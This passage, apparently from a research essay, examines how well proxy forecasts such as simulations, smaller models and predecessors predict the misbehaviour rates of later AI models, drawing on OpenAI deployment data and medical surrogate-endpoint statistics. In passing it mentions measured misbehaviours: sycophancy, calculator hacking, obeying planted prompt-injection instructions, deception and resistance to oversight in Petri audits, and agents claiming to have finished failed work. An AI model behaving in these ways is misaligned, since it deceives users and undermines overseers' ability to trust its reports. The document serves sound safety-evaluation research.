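An evaluator can't leave out calculator hacking, though. A team working down the simulation's list would have reached it second to last, even though it turned out to be more common than 12 of the other behaviours. Persistence would have ranked it 15th, which is only somewhat better. Calculator hacking is fairly harmless, but the coefficient would still be 0.83 if the misplaced behaviour were dangerous. Evaluators should therefore report the largest displacement alongside the coefficient.

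A team may care only about the top of the list. Both forecasts correctly identify the five most common behaviours, although the simulation puts them in the wrong order. Of the eight most common, the simulation identifies seven and persistence six, because persistence also misses hate. The simulation is therefore more useful to a team with time for eight safeguards, even though persistence has the better rank correlation. An evaluator who chooses the measure after seeing the results can therefore decide which forecast looks better.

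The winner also changes from one transition to the next. The published results allow the same calculation for nine categories of disallowed content at all three transitions, giving these Spearman correlations with the outcome.

| Model | Simulation | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

The simulation's advantage was clearest for GPT-5.1, when four of the nine rates more than doubled. At each of the later transitions, only two rates changed by that much. This fits the idea that simulation is most useful when behaviour changes a lot, but the result could easily be luck, since it rests on nine categories and one such transition, forecast after the fact.

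### Which model is worse

Comparing models on a single behaviour is a harder test, because a proxy cannot score well merely by reflecting that some behaviours are always more common than others. Forecasting whether a behaviour will become more or less common between two successive models is a test of this kind, and the simulation got 20 of 27 such forecasts right.

Using the older conversations from WildChat, Sheahan and Carroll ranked five OpenAI models within each of 18 categories, once by their rates in use and once by their rates on WildChat. The mean Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.57, so a typical ranking was about as far off as one with the first and third models swapped, which gives 0.6. Of the 120 possible orders of five models, 21 score at least 0.6, so a single category would prove little. The average over 18 categories is very unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.00002),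 but the categories are not independent, because the same five models appear in all of them and a model that behaves better in general will rank well in many.

Williams and colleagues report a pairwise accuracy of 63.9% for WildChat on three of these models, which corresponds to a τ of only about 0.28. WildChat gives some indication of which model is worse, but a developer who used it to choose between two models would often choose wrongly.

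Sheahan and Carroll found much closer agreement when they compared overall scores. They had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without using a fixed list of faults. They then compared the results with published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool. In Petri, one model tries to draw bad behaviour out of another over many turns, and a judge model scores the transcript. For the 11 models with both scores, ρ was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order on both measures.

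The agreement between Petri and WildChat is surprising, because Petri tests for serious misbehaviour such as deception and resistance to oversight, while WildChat consists mostly of short, ordinary chats. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that WildChat may pick up a broad safety signal that extends to serious cases. Their more cautious explanation is that common faults such as hallucination and poor judgement about refusals may drive Petri's overall scores too. Both methods would then be measuring one general quality factor, and their agreement would provide little evidence about rare, serious failures. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right.

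The comparison has other limits. Petri is also a test, so the agreement is between two proxies, not between a proxy and an outcome. The judge came from OpenAI and may have favoured OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 reversed the order of only 5 of 105 pairs, but o3 is an OpenAI model too. Both sets of scores also followed a similar trend over time, so sorting the models by release date might agree with both nearly as well and would be the natural baseline for the comparison.

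*RehearsalBench* (2026) includes baselines of this kind. It ranks 12 models by how well they predict what happens when a company changes something, and compares the ranking with their accuracy on real changes. The rank correlation was 0.92. The benchmark ranking was right about which model forecast better in 89% of pairs, compared with 67% for a ranking by price and 60% for a popular leaderboard in the pairs it covered. But the model ranked second on the benchmark came fifth on real changes, because the models ranked fourth to eighth on real changes had almost the same score.

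### When the source model favours some models

The choice of model used to generate test material can change the order of the tested models. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) compared search systems on queries written by people and by language models. Nearly all the systems scored higher on the synthetic queries. Equal gains would have preserved the ranking, but systems built on the same language model that had generated the test material gained more.

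Evaluators who use a model to play the user face a similar problem. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) told simulated users to favour one agent by excusing its errors and accepting imperfect work. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of three existing methods for checking simulated users detected the bias. The researchers also compared six simulators. The one that best recovered a reference ranking of agents was not the one that behaved most like real users, so a proxy can get the order right for reasons that may not last.

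An evaluator can't assume that synthetic tests rank models in the same order as real ones. In *SciCoQA* (2026), which tests whether models can spot discrepancies between scientific papers and their code, results on artificial discrepancies correlated at 0.94 with results on real ones. But *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) found less agreement when it compared five language models that answer questions from retrieved documents, using questions written by people and by AI. For several combinations of dataset and measure, Kendall's τ between the two rankings was near zero or negative, so the synthetic questions sometimes reversed which model looked better.

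### Safety measures and training data

Evidence that proxies can rank safety measures is thin, partly because the measures often differ so little. For example, *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on several versions of a set of conversations to compare ways of filtering the data to prevent misbehaviour. The average *Petri* scores, on a scale of 1 to 10 where lower is better, were 2.91 with a filter based on forecasts of misbehaviour, 2.94 with a filter based on a classifier, 2.95 with no filter, and 3.04 with half the data dropped at random. Each score averages 1,500 audits, but the audits cover only 15 kinds of failure, and scores within a kind tend to move together. The study claims only that the forecast-based filter beat random dropping. When a test can't establish the order of the measures on today's model, there is no order for results from a later model to confirm or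 refute.

Developers have much more experience with a similar problem, choosing training data. Training a large model on every candidate dataset costs too much, so they train small models and assume that the datasets will rank in the same order for the large one. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *DataDecide* by training models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets. The order of the datasets at 150 million parameters matched the order at 1 billion in about 80% of pairs, which leaves about 60 of the 300 pairs wrong. Eight methods that extrapolated a trend over several sizes did no better with the same amount of compute, even though only a trend can predict that one dataset will overtake another.

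Accuracy also varied with the benchmark. Very small models predicted the order well on a test of easy science questions, but on a test of yes-or-no questions almost nothing short of the full-size run did. Magnusson and colleagues explain much of this by how widely the datasets' scores spread and by the noise, meaning how much a score varies when they repeat the training. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that the ratio of spread to noise correlated at 0.79 with pairwise accuracy across benchmarks, while neither quantity alone correlated well.

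The same ratio helps explain the results for OpenAI's models. The 20 risks for GPT-5.4 span a factor of almost 150, so even a noisy forecast orders most pairs correctly. Successive models often differ on a given risk by less than a factor of 1.5, which noise can easily hide. Before running a backtest, an evaluator could estimate the ratio from existing models and skip the comparisons that cannot give a clear result.

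A finer measure can improve the ratio. On two programming benchmarks, Magnusson and colleagues found that small models solved too few problems for their scores to be informative. When they instead measured how much probability a model gave to the correct answer, pairwise accuracy rose from about chance to 80%. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measures how well small models predict the words of a solution written by a stronger model. The best of its 80 measures ordered more than 85% of the DataDecide pairs correctly, using models that took about 1/100,000 of the computing power of the large ones. An evaluator with access to a model's probabilities might similarly measure how close the model comes to a rare misbehaviour, as well as count how often it happens.

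Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) also found in *Small-to-Large Generalization* that a proxy can be useful without being good at the task. On some tests, small models did no better than guessing, yet their losses (a measure of how badly they predict text) rose and fell with those of a large model as the training data changed. The agreement was weaker for the smallest models on two question-answering tests, so it depended on both the task and the size of the gap between the models.

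### Orders that depend on an arbitrary setting

The 80% figure comes from training runs that used the same settings for every dataset at a given model size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object that developers tune a large model's settings to its data, so a ranking under fixed settings may not apply. They ranked 23 datasets using small models and compared the result with the ranking from larger models tuned separately for each dataset. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was below 0.75 when the small models used the usual learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model, and rose above 0.92 when they used much smaller ones.

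In one comparison, two versions of the same dataset changed places after a slight increase in the learning rate. Wang and colleagues explain this with an approximation for a single training step. If η is the learning rate, the loss on test data changes by about

−η(*g*ₜ · *g*) + ½η²(*g*ᵀ*Hg*)

where *g* and *g*ₜ are the gradients of the loss on the training data and on the test data, and *H* describes how the test loss curves. The first term measures how well the training data match the test data. When η is tiny, this term dominates and determines the order of the datasets. As η grows, the second term grows faster, and a dataset with a worse match can come out ahead.

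Some settings in a safety evaluation are as easy to choose without much thought as a learning rate, such as the wording of the standing instructions, the grader, and the prompt that specifies what the source model should write. If a small change to one of these settings reverses the order of two risks today, we have little reason to expect that order to hold for the next source model. An evaluator can test for such reversals before any stronger model exists.

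When the exact order could easily change, predicting a shortlist may be safer. Wang and Kanamori studied how many times to repeat a scarce dataset during training. The best number for small models was often not the best for large ones, so they used the trend across three small sizes to pick three candidates out of seven before training the larger models. On both datasets, the shortlist contained the best of the seven at both larger sizes. Choosing the three options that did best on the largest small model gave worse results. For risks, the corresponding claim would be that the stronger model's most common failure will be one of a few named in advance.

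### What a correct order leaves open

Estimated rates can put risks in the right order even when the rates themselves are far off. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) sorted customer-service tasks by how often an agent completed them when a language model played the customer, then had people play the customer instead. With people in the United States, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never completed with the simulated customer, and 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed in 60% of simulated runs. The first group was still harder, but the gap shrank from 60 percentage points to about 8. Part of the shrinkage is probably noise, because the sorting relied on only five runs per task.

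The completion rate also depends on the source model. The same agent completed 67.0% of tasks when Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer and 75.9% when the newer Sonnet 4.5 did. Seshadri and colleagues can't tell how much of the difference comes from Sonnet 4.5's greater ability and how much from its possible exposure to the benchmark in training. Either way, an evaluator who tested one agent with the older source model and another with the newer one could easily rank the agents wrongly.

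A ranking of risks also can't show whether a rate has crossed a threshold. Harassment ranked sixth both in OpenAI's simulation and in actual use, but the forecast rate was 36.5 per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 63.4. If OpenAI had set a ceiling of 50, the forecast would have wrongly indicated that the model was under it.

A forecast that ranks behaviours correctly by frequency can still rank them wrongly by harm. Suppose a team counts one reply with self-harm content as ten times as harmful as one harassing reply. The simulation correctly predicted more harassment than self-harm content, by 36.5 to 5.5. Weighted by harm, the forecast becomes 36.5 to 55, so the team would work on self-harm first. The real rates were 63.4 and 3.7, or 63.4 to 37 after weighting, so harassment should have come first. To compare harms, the team needs to know how much more common one behaviour is than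 another, and a ranking doesn't show that.

Finally, a ranking covers only the behaviours on the list. If a new behaviour, as calculator hacking once was, becomes the most common failure, the rank correlation for the old list can still be 1, because adding a behaviour at the top doesn't change the order of the others.

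## Whether errors lean the same way each time

Forecasts that are always wrong can still be useful if their errors are consistent. Suppose that at each of several transitions, agents obeyed about twice as many planted instructions as the evaluator forecast. The evaluator can double the next forecast and expect to come close. If the forecasts were instead always too high, sometimes slightly and sometimes by a factor of ten, the evaluator can't tell what the next rate will be, but has some reason to expect it to stay below the forecast, which can then serve as a ceiling.

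The *direction of error* is whether a forecast was too low or too high. Setting a ceiling requires only that the errors have a consistent direction, while correcting a forecast also requires that they be fairly consistent in size.

| Past forecasts | What to do with the next one |
|---|---|
| Too low each time, by a similar factor | Multiply it by that factor |
| Too low each time, by varying factors | Treat it as a floor |
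| Too high each time, by a similar factor | Divide it by that factor |
| Too high each time, by varying factors | Treat it as a ceiling |
| Sometimes too low, sometimes too high | Leave it alone and expect errors both ways |

An evaluator can also try to set a ceiling deliberately by testing only the most effective of many messages from the weaker source, but only backtests can show whether the resulting rates stay above those for the stronger model's ordinary text.

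### Why low forecasts cost more

A forecast that is too high may lead a developer to delay a release or build an unnecessary safeguard, while one that is too low may lead it to release a model that does harm at a rate nobody prepared for. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that underestimates give developers a false sense of security. They tested models on up to 1,000 queries to forecast the probability that the most dangerous of up to 90,000 queries would draw out harmful instructions. Their main method underestimated this probability 34% of the time and a simpler method 72%, whereas an unbiased method would do so half the time. The main method therefore errs mostly on the safer side, but its forecasts would make poor upper bounds because the real probability exceeded about a third of them.

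The difference in harm between forecasts that are too low and too high also affects which number a forecaster should give. Suppose each unit of error does *k* times as much harm when the forecast is too low. Raising the forecast by one unit then reduces the harm by *k* if the outcome lies above it and adds 1 if the outcome lies below. These effects balance when the outcome has a probability of *k*/(*k* + 1) of falling below the forecast. If *k* is 9, the best forecast has a 90% chance of being too high. The forecaster should publish a central estimate as well, or a later evaluator could mistake the deliberate safety margin for a bias and remove it.

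### Reasons to expect forecasts that are too low

A weaker source model may write less persuasive text than its successor, so fewer agents act on it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had language models argue about politics with almost 77,000 people. Across the models, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.6 percentage points to the shift in opinion.

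However, that trend is a poor guide to any single transition between models. Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable increase with scale among models that companies had given their own final training. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 11.8 points, while the larger GPT-4.5 shifted them by only 10.5. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o, probably the same size as the March one, shifted them by 8.6. Changes in training after the initial phase can therefore matter about as much as a hundredfold increase in scale, for which the fitted trend predicts 3.2 points.

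*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models and concluded that recent gains in capability had made models substantially more persuasive. It also found large differences between developers, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok 4 the least. A more capable source model could therefore produce less persuasive text if it comes from a different company than the last one.

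Those experiments tested persuasion on people. There is less evidence for cases where the reader is also a model, and it comes from older systems. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), larger models were better at persuading a small Llama model. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) paired four sizes of Qwen model with each other and found that the size of the model being persuaded mattered far more than the persuader's. In a direct backtest the reader stays the same, so only the persuader's size varies, which is the smaller of the two influences.

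Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) found in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* that red-teaming (trying to provoke a model into misbehaving) succeeds less often as the tested model becomes more capable relative to the attacker. Tests with a weak attacker may therefore understate what a stronger one could achieve.

### Reasons to expect forecasts that are too high

Weaker models also make more mistakes, and a model that reads mistakes tends to make more of its own. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 models problems along with one or two wrong solutions by other models, and told them to check those solutions first. Accuracy typically dropped by 10 to 20%. On one set of competition problems, a single wrong solution cut the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, from 52% to 18%, while GPT-5's accuracy hardly changed. Telling the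 models that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect. In a number puzzle, the models' answers were also closer in structure to the wrong solution when they had seen it than when they had not.

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, found larger effects in GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Mistakes in the conversation, whether the user's or the model's own, lowered performance by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding. The losses grew as a mistake recurred. According to *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), making models larger does not remove this effect.

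A stronger source would presumably make fewer mistakes and so cause fewer in the model that reads its output. Proxy inputs from a weaker source could therefore overstate the risk of misbehaviour that results from failure, such as claiming to have finished work that went wrong. But all three studies mainly measured wrong answers, and a model can answer wrongly without misbehaving.

Simulated customers can overstate or understate how often an agent succeeds with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 models play the customer in the same 165 tasks, with the same agent serving them. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. With most general-purpose models it succeeded more often, up to 77.8% of the time, because they cooperated too readily and volunteered information. With four models trained to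 imitate users it succeeded less often, probably because they followed their instructions poorly. The simulation with the highest success rate understated the agent's failure rate by a factor of 1.6.

The direction of error can also differ between measures. Judging the agent's conversations, GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than people did, but was slightly stricter than they were about whether it had completed the task. An evaluator who knows the direction of error for one behaviour should not assume it is the same for another.

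*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) compared seven simulated customers while keeping GPT-5.5 as the agent. The agent's average score ranged from 0.64 to 0.80 depending on the customer, and smaller customer models mostly produced lower scores. In the airline tasks, however, the highest score came with a fairly small open model, Qwen3.6-35B. The effect also depended on the type of mistake the customer made. The agent's success rate fell by about 52 percentage points when the customer strayed from its goal. It barely changed when the customer gave information before being asked, though the agent then made about one fewer tool call in successful conversations. The same weak source can make one part of a task harder and another easier, and its weakness alone is not enough to predict which effect will be larger.

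### Trends that reversed

Even a direction with a good explanation can change. In 2022, the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, gave prizes to 11 tasks. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, then tested those tasks on a model trained with about five times as much compute as any in the contest. Performance still fell with size on only four tasks, while it fell and then rose on six and rose throughout on one.

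Wei and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that such tasks contain an easier task that distracts medium-sized models. For example, one of the six tasks consists of multiple-choice questions containing the word "not". In their explanation, small models answer at random, medium-sized models have the relevant knowledge but ignore the "not", and large enough models take it into account.

Trends can also reverse as models get larger. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports that larger models at first did better on a test of prompt injection (planting instructions in what a model reads), but did worse beyond a certain size. An evaluator who extrapolated from the smaller models would have underestimated how often the largest ones obeyed the planted instructions.

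A proxy's error can also change direction from one model generation to the next. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) scored Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In the 2.5 generation, the large Pro model scored 1.94 and the smaller Flash model 1.71 (higher is worse). In the next generation, Pro scored 1.46 and Flash 1.53. An evaluator who used Flash as a proxy for Pro would have underestimated Pro's sycophancy the first time and slightly overestimated it the second.

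Using a model's predecessor as the proxy is no safer. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. Using the older model's violation rate to predict the newer one's would have overestimated it in five families and underestimated it in four, including by 23 percentage points for Grok and 15 for GPT.

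### Nine categories at three transitions

OpenAI's deployment simulation is the best available record for checking whether forecast errors lean in a consistent direction. The table divides each outcome by its forecast, using the rates Williams and colleagues published for nine categories of disallowed content. A number above 1 means the forecast was too low.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
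|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 1.82 | 1.92 | 1.74 |
| Graphic violence | 1.08 | 2.04 | 1.19 |
| Help with violent crime | 1.38 | 4.02 | 1.00 |
| Sexual content | 0.82 | 2.35 | 1.20 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.04 | 0.73 | 1.56 |
| Hate | 1.88 | 0.64 | 1.55 |
| Extremism | 1.54 | 0.62 | 3.54 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 1.11 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 3.85 | 0.67 |
| Geometric mean | 1.33 | 1.42 | 1.34 |

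Of the 27 forecasts, 18 were too low, eight were too high and one was a tie. Low forecasts outnumbered high ones each time, by seven to two, five to four and six to two. In 26 coin tosses, a split at least this uneven comes up about 8% of the time. The categories share models, conversations and software, so their errors tend to go in the same direction, which makes the evidence weaker than the 8% figure implies. The lean towards low forecasts is suggestive, but it could be chance. Rising rates alone don't explain it, because a persistence forecast, which assumes no change, would have been too low in only 14 of the 27 cases.

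The record is much weaker for single categories. Only harassment and graphic violence had forecasts that were too low all three times. If each forecast were equally likely to be too high or too low, a category would have a 1 in 4 chance of missing in the same direction all three times. An average of 2.25 of the nine categories would do so by chance, so the record does not establish a bias in any of them. Harassment is the most likely to have a real bias, because its error also stayed about the same size, while the error for graphic violence varied between 1.1 and 2.0.

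The forecasts were usually too low when the real rate rose and too high when it fell. They were too low all 14 times the rate rose. In the 13 cases where it fell, they were too high eight times, too low four times and right once. The pattern is clearest for hate, where the real rate rose, fell and rose again, and the forecasts were too low, too high and too low.

Part of this is a statistical artefact, because a chance increase in the measured rate makes a rise look larger and the forecast look lower. But the simulation may also understate real change. Experiments by Nam and colleagues suggest that models tend to repeat what is already in a conversation, which here includes the old model's replies. If the simulation does understate change, its forecasts are too low when a behaviour is becoming more common, which is the case that matters most for safety.

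The lean looks more serious across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4. Twelve forecasts were too low and seven too high, an unremarkable split, but all nine errors larger than a factor of 1.5 were underestimates. Part of the lean is unrelated to the older source model, since the simulated environment caused most of the largest errors.

### Correcting a forecast

Corrections should use logarithms, so that an outcome at twice the forecast and an outcome at half the forecast cancel out. A plain average of those ratios, 2 and 0.5, would be 1.25 and would suggest a bias where there is none. For each past transition *i*, the evaluator calculates

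*e*ᵢ = log(outcomeᵢ / forecastᵢ)

and takes the average, *b*. The corrected forecast is the new forecast multiplied by exp(*b*).

For harassment, the first two forecasts were too low by factors of 1.82 and 1.92, so the correction factor is √(1.82 × 1.92) ≈ 1.87. It raises the GPT-5.4 forecast from 36.5 to 68.3 per 100,000 replies. The real rate was 63.4, so the correction reduces the error from a factor of 1.74 to 1.08. With a ceiling of 50, the corrected forecast would have given OpenAI a correct warning that the model exceeded it.

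The same correction makes forecasts worse when the errors change direction. The forecast of hate for GPT-5.1 was too low by a factor of 1.88. An evaluator who corrected for this would have raised the GPT-5.2 forecast from 27.6 to 51.9, but the real rate was 17.8. The error would have grown from a factor of 1.55 to a factor of 2.92. Correcting only for the latest error would not have helped either. The GPT-5.2 forecast was too high, so the evaluator would have lowered the GPT-5.4 forecast from 25.1 to 16.2, further from the real rate of 39.0.

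A correction can make a forecast worse even when the new error is in the same direction as the earlier ones. It improves the forecast only if the correction factor is smaller than the square of the new error. For graphic violence, the first two transitions give a correction factor of 1.48. The GPT-5.4 forecast was too low by a factor of 1.19, whose square is 1.42, so the correction overshoots and leaves a slightly larger error, a factor of 1.24.

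Pooling categories makes a correction less sensitive to such swings. Correcting each of the nine GPT-5.4 forecasts by its own category's record raises the average error (a geometric mean) from 1.48 to 1.62. Correcting them all by one shared factor of 1.38, taken from all nine categories at the first two transitions, lowers it from 1.48 to 1.41 and improves six of the nine forecasts. The gain is small and comes from a single transition, and both methods were tried after the results were known. The three geometric means in the table also agree more closely than future ones are likely to, since the ratios for GPT-5.2 alone range from 0.59 to 4.02. Still, a shared correction is more sensible when each category has only two past errors.

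An evaluator could turn forecasts that miss in both directions into ceilings by multiplying them by the largest past shortfall. At the first two transitions, the largest shortfall was a factor of 4.0, for violent crime. Four times the GPT-5.4 forecast would have exceeded the real rate in all nine categories, often by a wide margin. For harassment, the ceiling would have been 146, more than twice the real rate. The same factor would have failed for calculator hacking, which is not one of the nine categories. Its ceiling would have been 6.8 per 100,000, but its real rate was 35.2.

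Researchers can also correct the source's text instead of the resulting number. Zhou and colleagues tried this on 50 tasks by instructing GPT-5-mini to behave more like the real customers they had observed. Some of its habits became more like people's, but the average gap between the agent's success rate with simulated customers and its success rate with real ones grew from 18 to 29 percentage points.

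A correction also stops being valid once the cause of the bias is gone. If the harassment forecasts were low because of software that OpenAI has since repaired, multiplying the next forecast by 1.8 would make it about 1.8 times too high. Before reusing an old correction, an evaluator could run a released model on its own conversations in both the old and the repaired environment, and keep only the part of the correction still needed after the repair.

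## How many generation transitions are needed

Correcting for past errors improved the forecast for harassment and worsened the one for hate, but neither correction used more than two transitions. The number of transitions needed depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. Suppose for now that the evaluator chose one forecasting method in advance, since trying many and keeping the best makes any record look better. Suppose also that transitions are independent and equally hard to forecast, though this is probably too optimistic.

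### Sample sizes for three claims

The easiest claim to support is that forecasts tend to err in one direction. If each forecast were equally likely to be too low or too high, the probability that five in a row would be too low is (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%. Five transitions are therefore enough to meet the usual 5% threshold, but four are not (1/16, or about 6%). This holds only if the evaluator named the direction beforehand. Otherwise, five forecasts that were all too high would also have counted, which doubles the probability to 1/16, and the evaluator needs six transitions. If the direction was named but one forecast missed the other way, the evaluator needs eight, because the probability of at least seven heads in eight coin tosses is 3.5%.

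The same test can show whether a method beats persistence, counting each transition as one win or loss. On the nine categories of disallowed content, OpenAI's simulation had a better rank correlation than persistence at two of three transitions. If wins and losses were equally likely, a method would win at least two of three half the time.

Ruling out a coin toss doesn't establish that a method is reliable, and a ceiling needs reliability. Suppose a ceiling fails at any given transition with probability *p*. As with the bound on planted instructions, setting the chance of a clean record, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ after *n* transitions, to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that the record still allows with 95% confidence:

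*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After three transitions without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 63%. To bring that upper limit below 5%, the evaluator needs 59 transitions without a failure, or 93 with one. OpenAI made five transitions in the 11 months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. At that pace, 59 would take about 11 years.

For a corrected rate, the evaluator averages the past log errors to get *b* and calculates their standard deviation *s*. If the errors follow a normal distribution with variance σ², the next one will differ from *b* for two reasons. It has its own scatter, with variance σ², and *b* is only an estimate, with variance σ²/*n*. The total is σ²(1 + 1/*n*). Because *s* is also an estimate from the same few errors, Student's *t* distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom replaces the normal one, and the 95% prediction interval for the next log error is

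*b* ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*)

Suppose *s* is ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405, so errors typically differ from their average by a factor of 1.5. With three transitions, *t* is 4.30 and the half-width is 4.30 × 0.405 × 1.155 ≈ 2.01. Since e^2.01 ≈ 7.5, the true rate could be as high as 7.5 times the corrected forecast or as low as 1/7.5 of it.

| Transitions | Chance that all errors go the named way by luck | Failure rate a clean record still allows | Corrected rate holds within a factor of |
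|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 78% | 550 |
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 63% | 7.5 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 45% | 3.4 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 26% | 2.6 |
| 59 | negligible | 5% | 2.3 |

For a corrected rate, the third transition helps a lot, but transitions after the tenth hardly help. Even an endless record would leave an uncertainty of a factor of 2.2, because transitions differ from one another.

OpenAI's real errors scatter more than this in most categories. The formula gives factors from 1.3 for harassment to about 100 for self-harm, with a median of 14, when applied to the three published errors in each of the nine categories. The low factor for harassment may be luck, because with only three errors per category, one of the nine is likely to look consistent by chance.

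### Why more conversations and categories don't help much

OpenAI's record contains about 1.3 million conversations and 60 pairs of forecasts and outcomes, but only three transitions.

More conversations reduce only the sampling noise. If a forecast and its outcome are each based on 100 flagged replies, noise adds about 1/100 + 1/100 = 0.02 to the variance of the log error. Scatter between transitions by a factor of 1.5 adds another 0.164, so the typical error is a factor of 1.54. With 10,000 flagged replies on each side, it falls only to 1.50.

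More categories help only to the extent that their errors are unrelated. Survey statisticians use the *design effect* to correct for results that come in clusters. The average of *m* results with a correlation of ρ has a variance 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as large as if they were independent. So *k* transitions with *m* categories each are worth

*km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent results. With three transitions, 20 categories and a correlation of 0.5, this is 60/10.5 ≈ 6. Adding categories can never raise it above *k*/ρ, which is also 6.

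The value of 0.5 is only an illustration. The rates that Williams and colleagues published for nine categories give a rough estimate of about zero. The average forecast was too low by nearly the same factor at all three transitions, which is closer agreement than nine unrelated errors per transition would usually produce. On that estimate, the 27 errors count as 27 unrelated errors.

There are two reasons not to rely on this. A fault present at all three transitions, such as a mismatch in the software that generated every reply, would shift all three averages equally and wouldn't show up as correlation. A fault that affects every category at once may also not have happened yet, and seeing none in three transitions is consistent with one occurring at up to 63% of future transitions. The sizes of the errors do seem to cluster, since four of the nine forecasts for GPT-5.2 were wrong by more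 than a factor of 2, compared with one each for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4.

### Patients and trials

Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. A *surrogate endpoint* is a measurement they use in place of the outcome they care about, usually because it is available sooner. In cancer trials, for example, they often use the time until the disease progresses in place of how long the patient survives.

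Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, require two kinds of association. Patients whose cancer progresses later should also live longer, and trials in which the treatment delays progression more should also show larger gains in survival. A single trial with many patients can establish the association across patients, but a doctor who wants to judge a new drug by its effect on progression needs the association across trials.

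Let αᵢ be the treatment's effect on the surrogate in trial *i*, and βᵢ its effect on survival. Each trial gives one point, (αᵢ, βᵢ). With a single trial, the only way to predict β from α is to draw a line through that point and the origin. Without a second point, we can't estimate how far trials scatter around the line, so we can't calculate a prediction interval.

For proxy inputs, conversations correspond to patients and generation transitions to trials. Each transition gives one point per behaviour, which pairs the predicted change in the behaviour's rate (α) with the real change (β). OpenAI's record therefore has three points for each behaviour.

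One of Buyse and colleagues' examples used four trials of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, with 1,194 patients in total. In the two larger trials, the correlation between progression and survival across patients was 0.94, with a confidence interval of 0.94 to 0.95. Four trials were too few to estimate the second kind of association, so the researchers split the larger ones by treatment centre to get 50 units. Across these units, the effect on progression explained about 94% of the variance in the effect on survival (a trial-level *R*² of 0.94).

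All four trials compared the same two drug combinations, so the 50 units tested the surrogate on only one comparison. An evaluator could likewise split a transition into 50 groups of users, by product or language, but this would still test the proxy on only one pair of source models.

Results for one disease may not hold for another. *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Molenberghs, 2022) gives a trial-level *R*² of only 0.57 for the same surrogate in advanced colorectal cancer. With unlimited data, a fraction 1 − *R*² of the original variance remains in a prediction, so the remaining standard deviation is 24% of the original for ovarian cancer and 66% for colorectal cancer.

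Surrogates often fail this test. *The strength of association between surrogate end points and survival in oncology* (Prasad, Kim and colleagues, 2015) found 65 trial-level correlations between surrogates and survival in 36 articles. It classed 52% as weak (0.7 or less), 25% as medium and 23% as strong (0.85 or more). Only five of the articles had tried to include unpublished trials, and those five covered 352 of 684 eligible trials.

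Later work has not changed the picture much. *A systematic review of meta-analyses assessing the validity of tumour response endpoints* (Cooper, Tappenden and colleagues, 2020) covered 63 studies of whether shrinking tumours predict longer survival or slower progression. The strength of the association varied widely, with no clear pattern by type of cancer. In 2026, *Progression-free survival 2 (PFS2) as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival* reported a correlation of 0.71 for breast cancer, but with a wide 95% confidence interval of 0.20 to 0.89.

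Germany's institute for assessing medical treatments, IQWiG, allows for such uncertainty. *Radiographic progression-free survival as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival* (2026) describes its rule, under which a correlation counts as high only if the lower end of its confidence interval is at least 0.85. By a standard approximation (Fisher's transformation, with a standard error of 1/√(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of trials), an observed correlation of 0.95 would need 15 trials to meet this rule, and one of 0.90 would need 86. With only three generation transitions as data points, the approximation gives no confidence interval, because calculating the standard error would mean dividing by zero.

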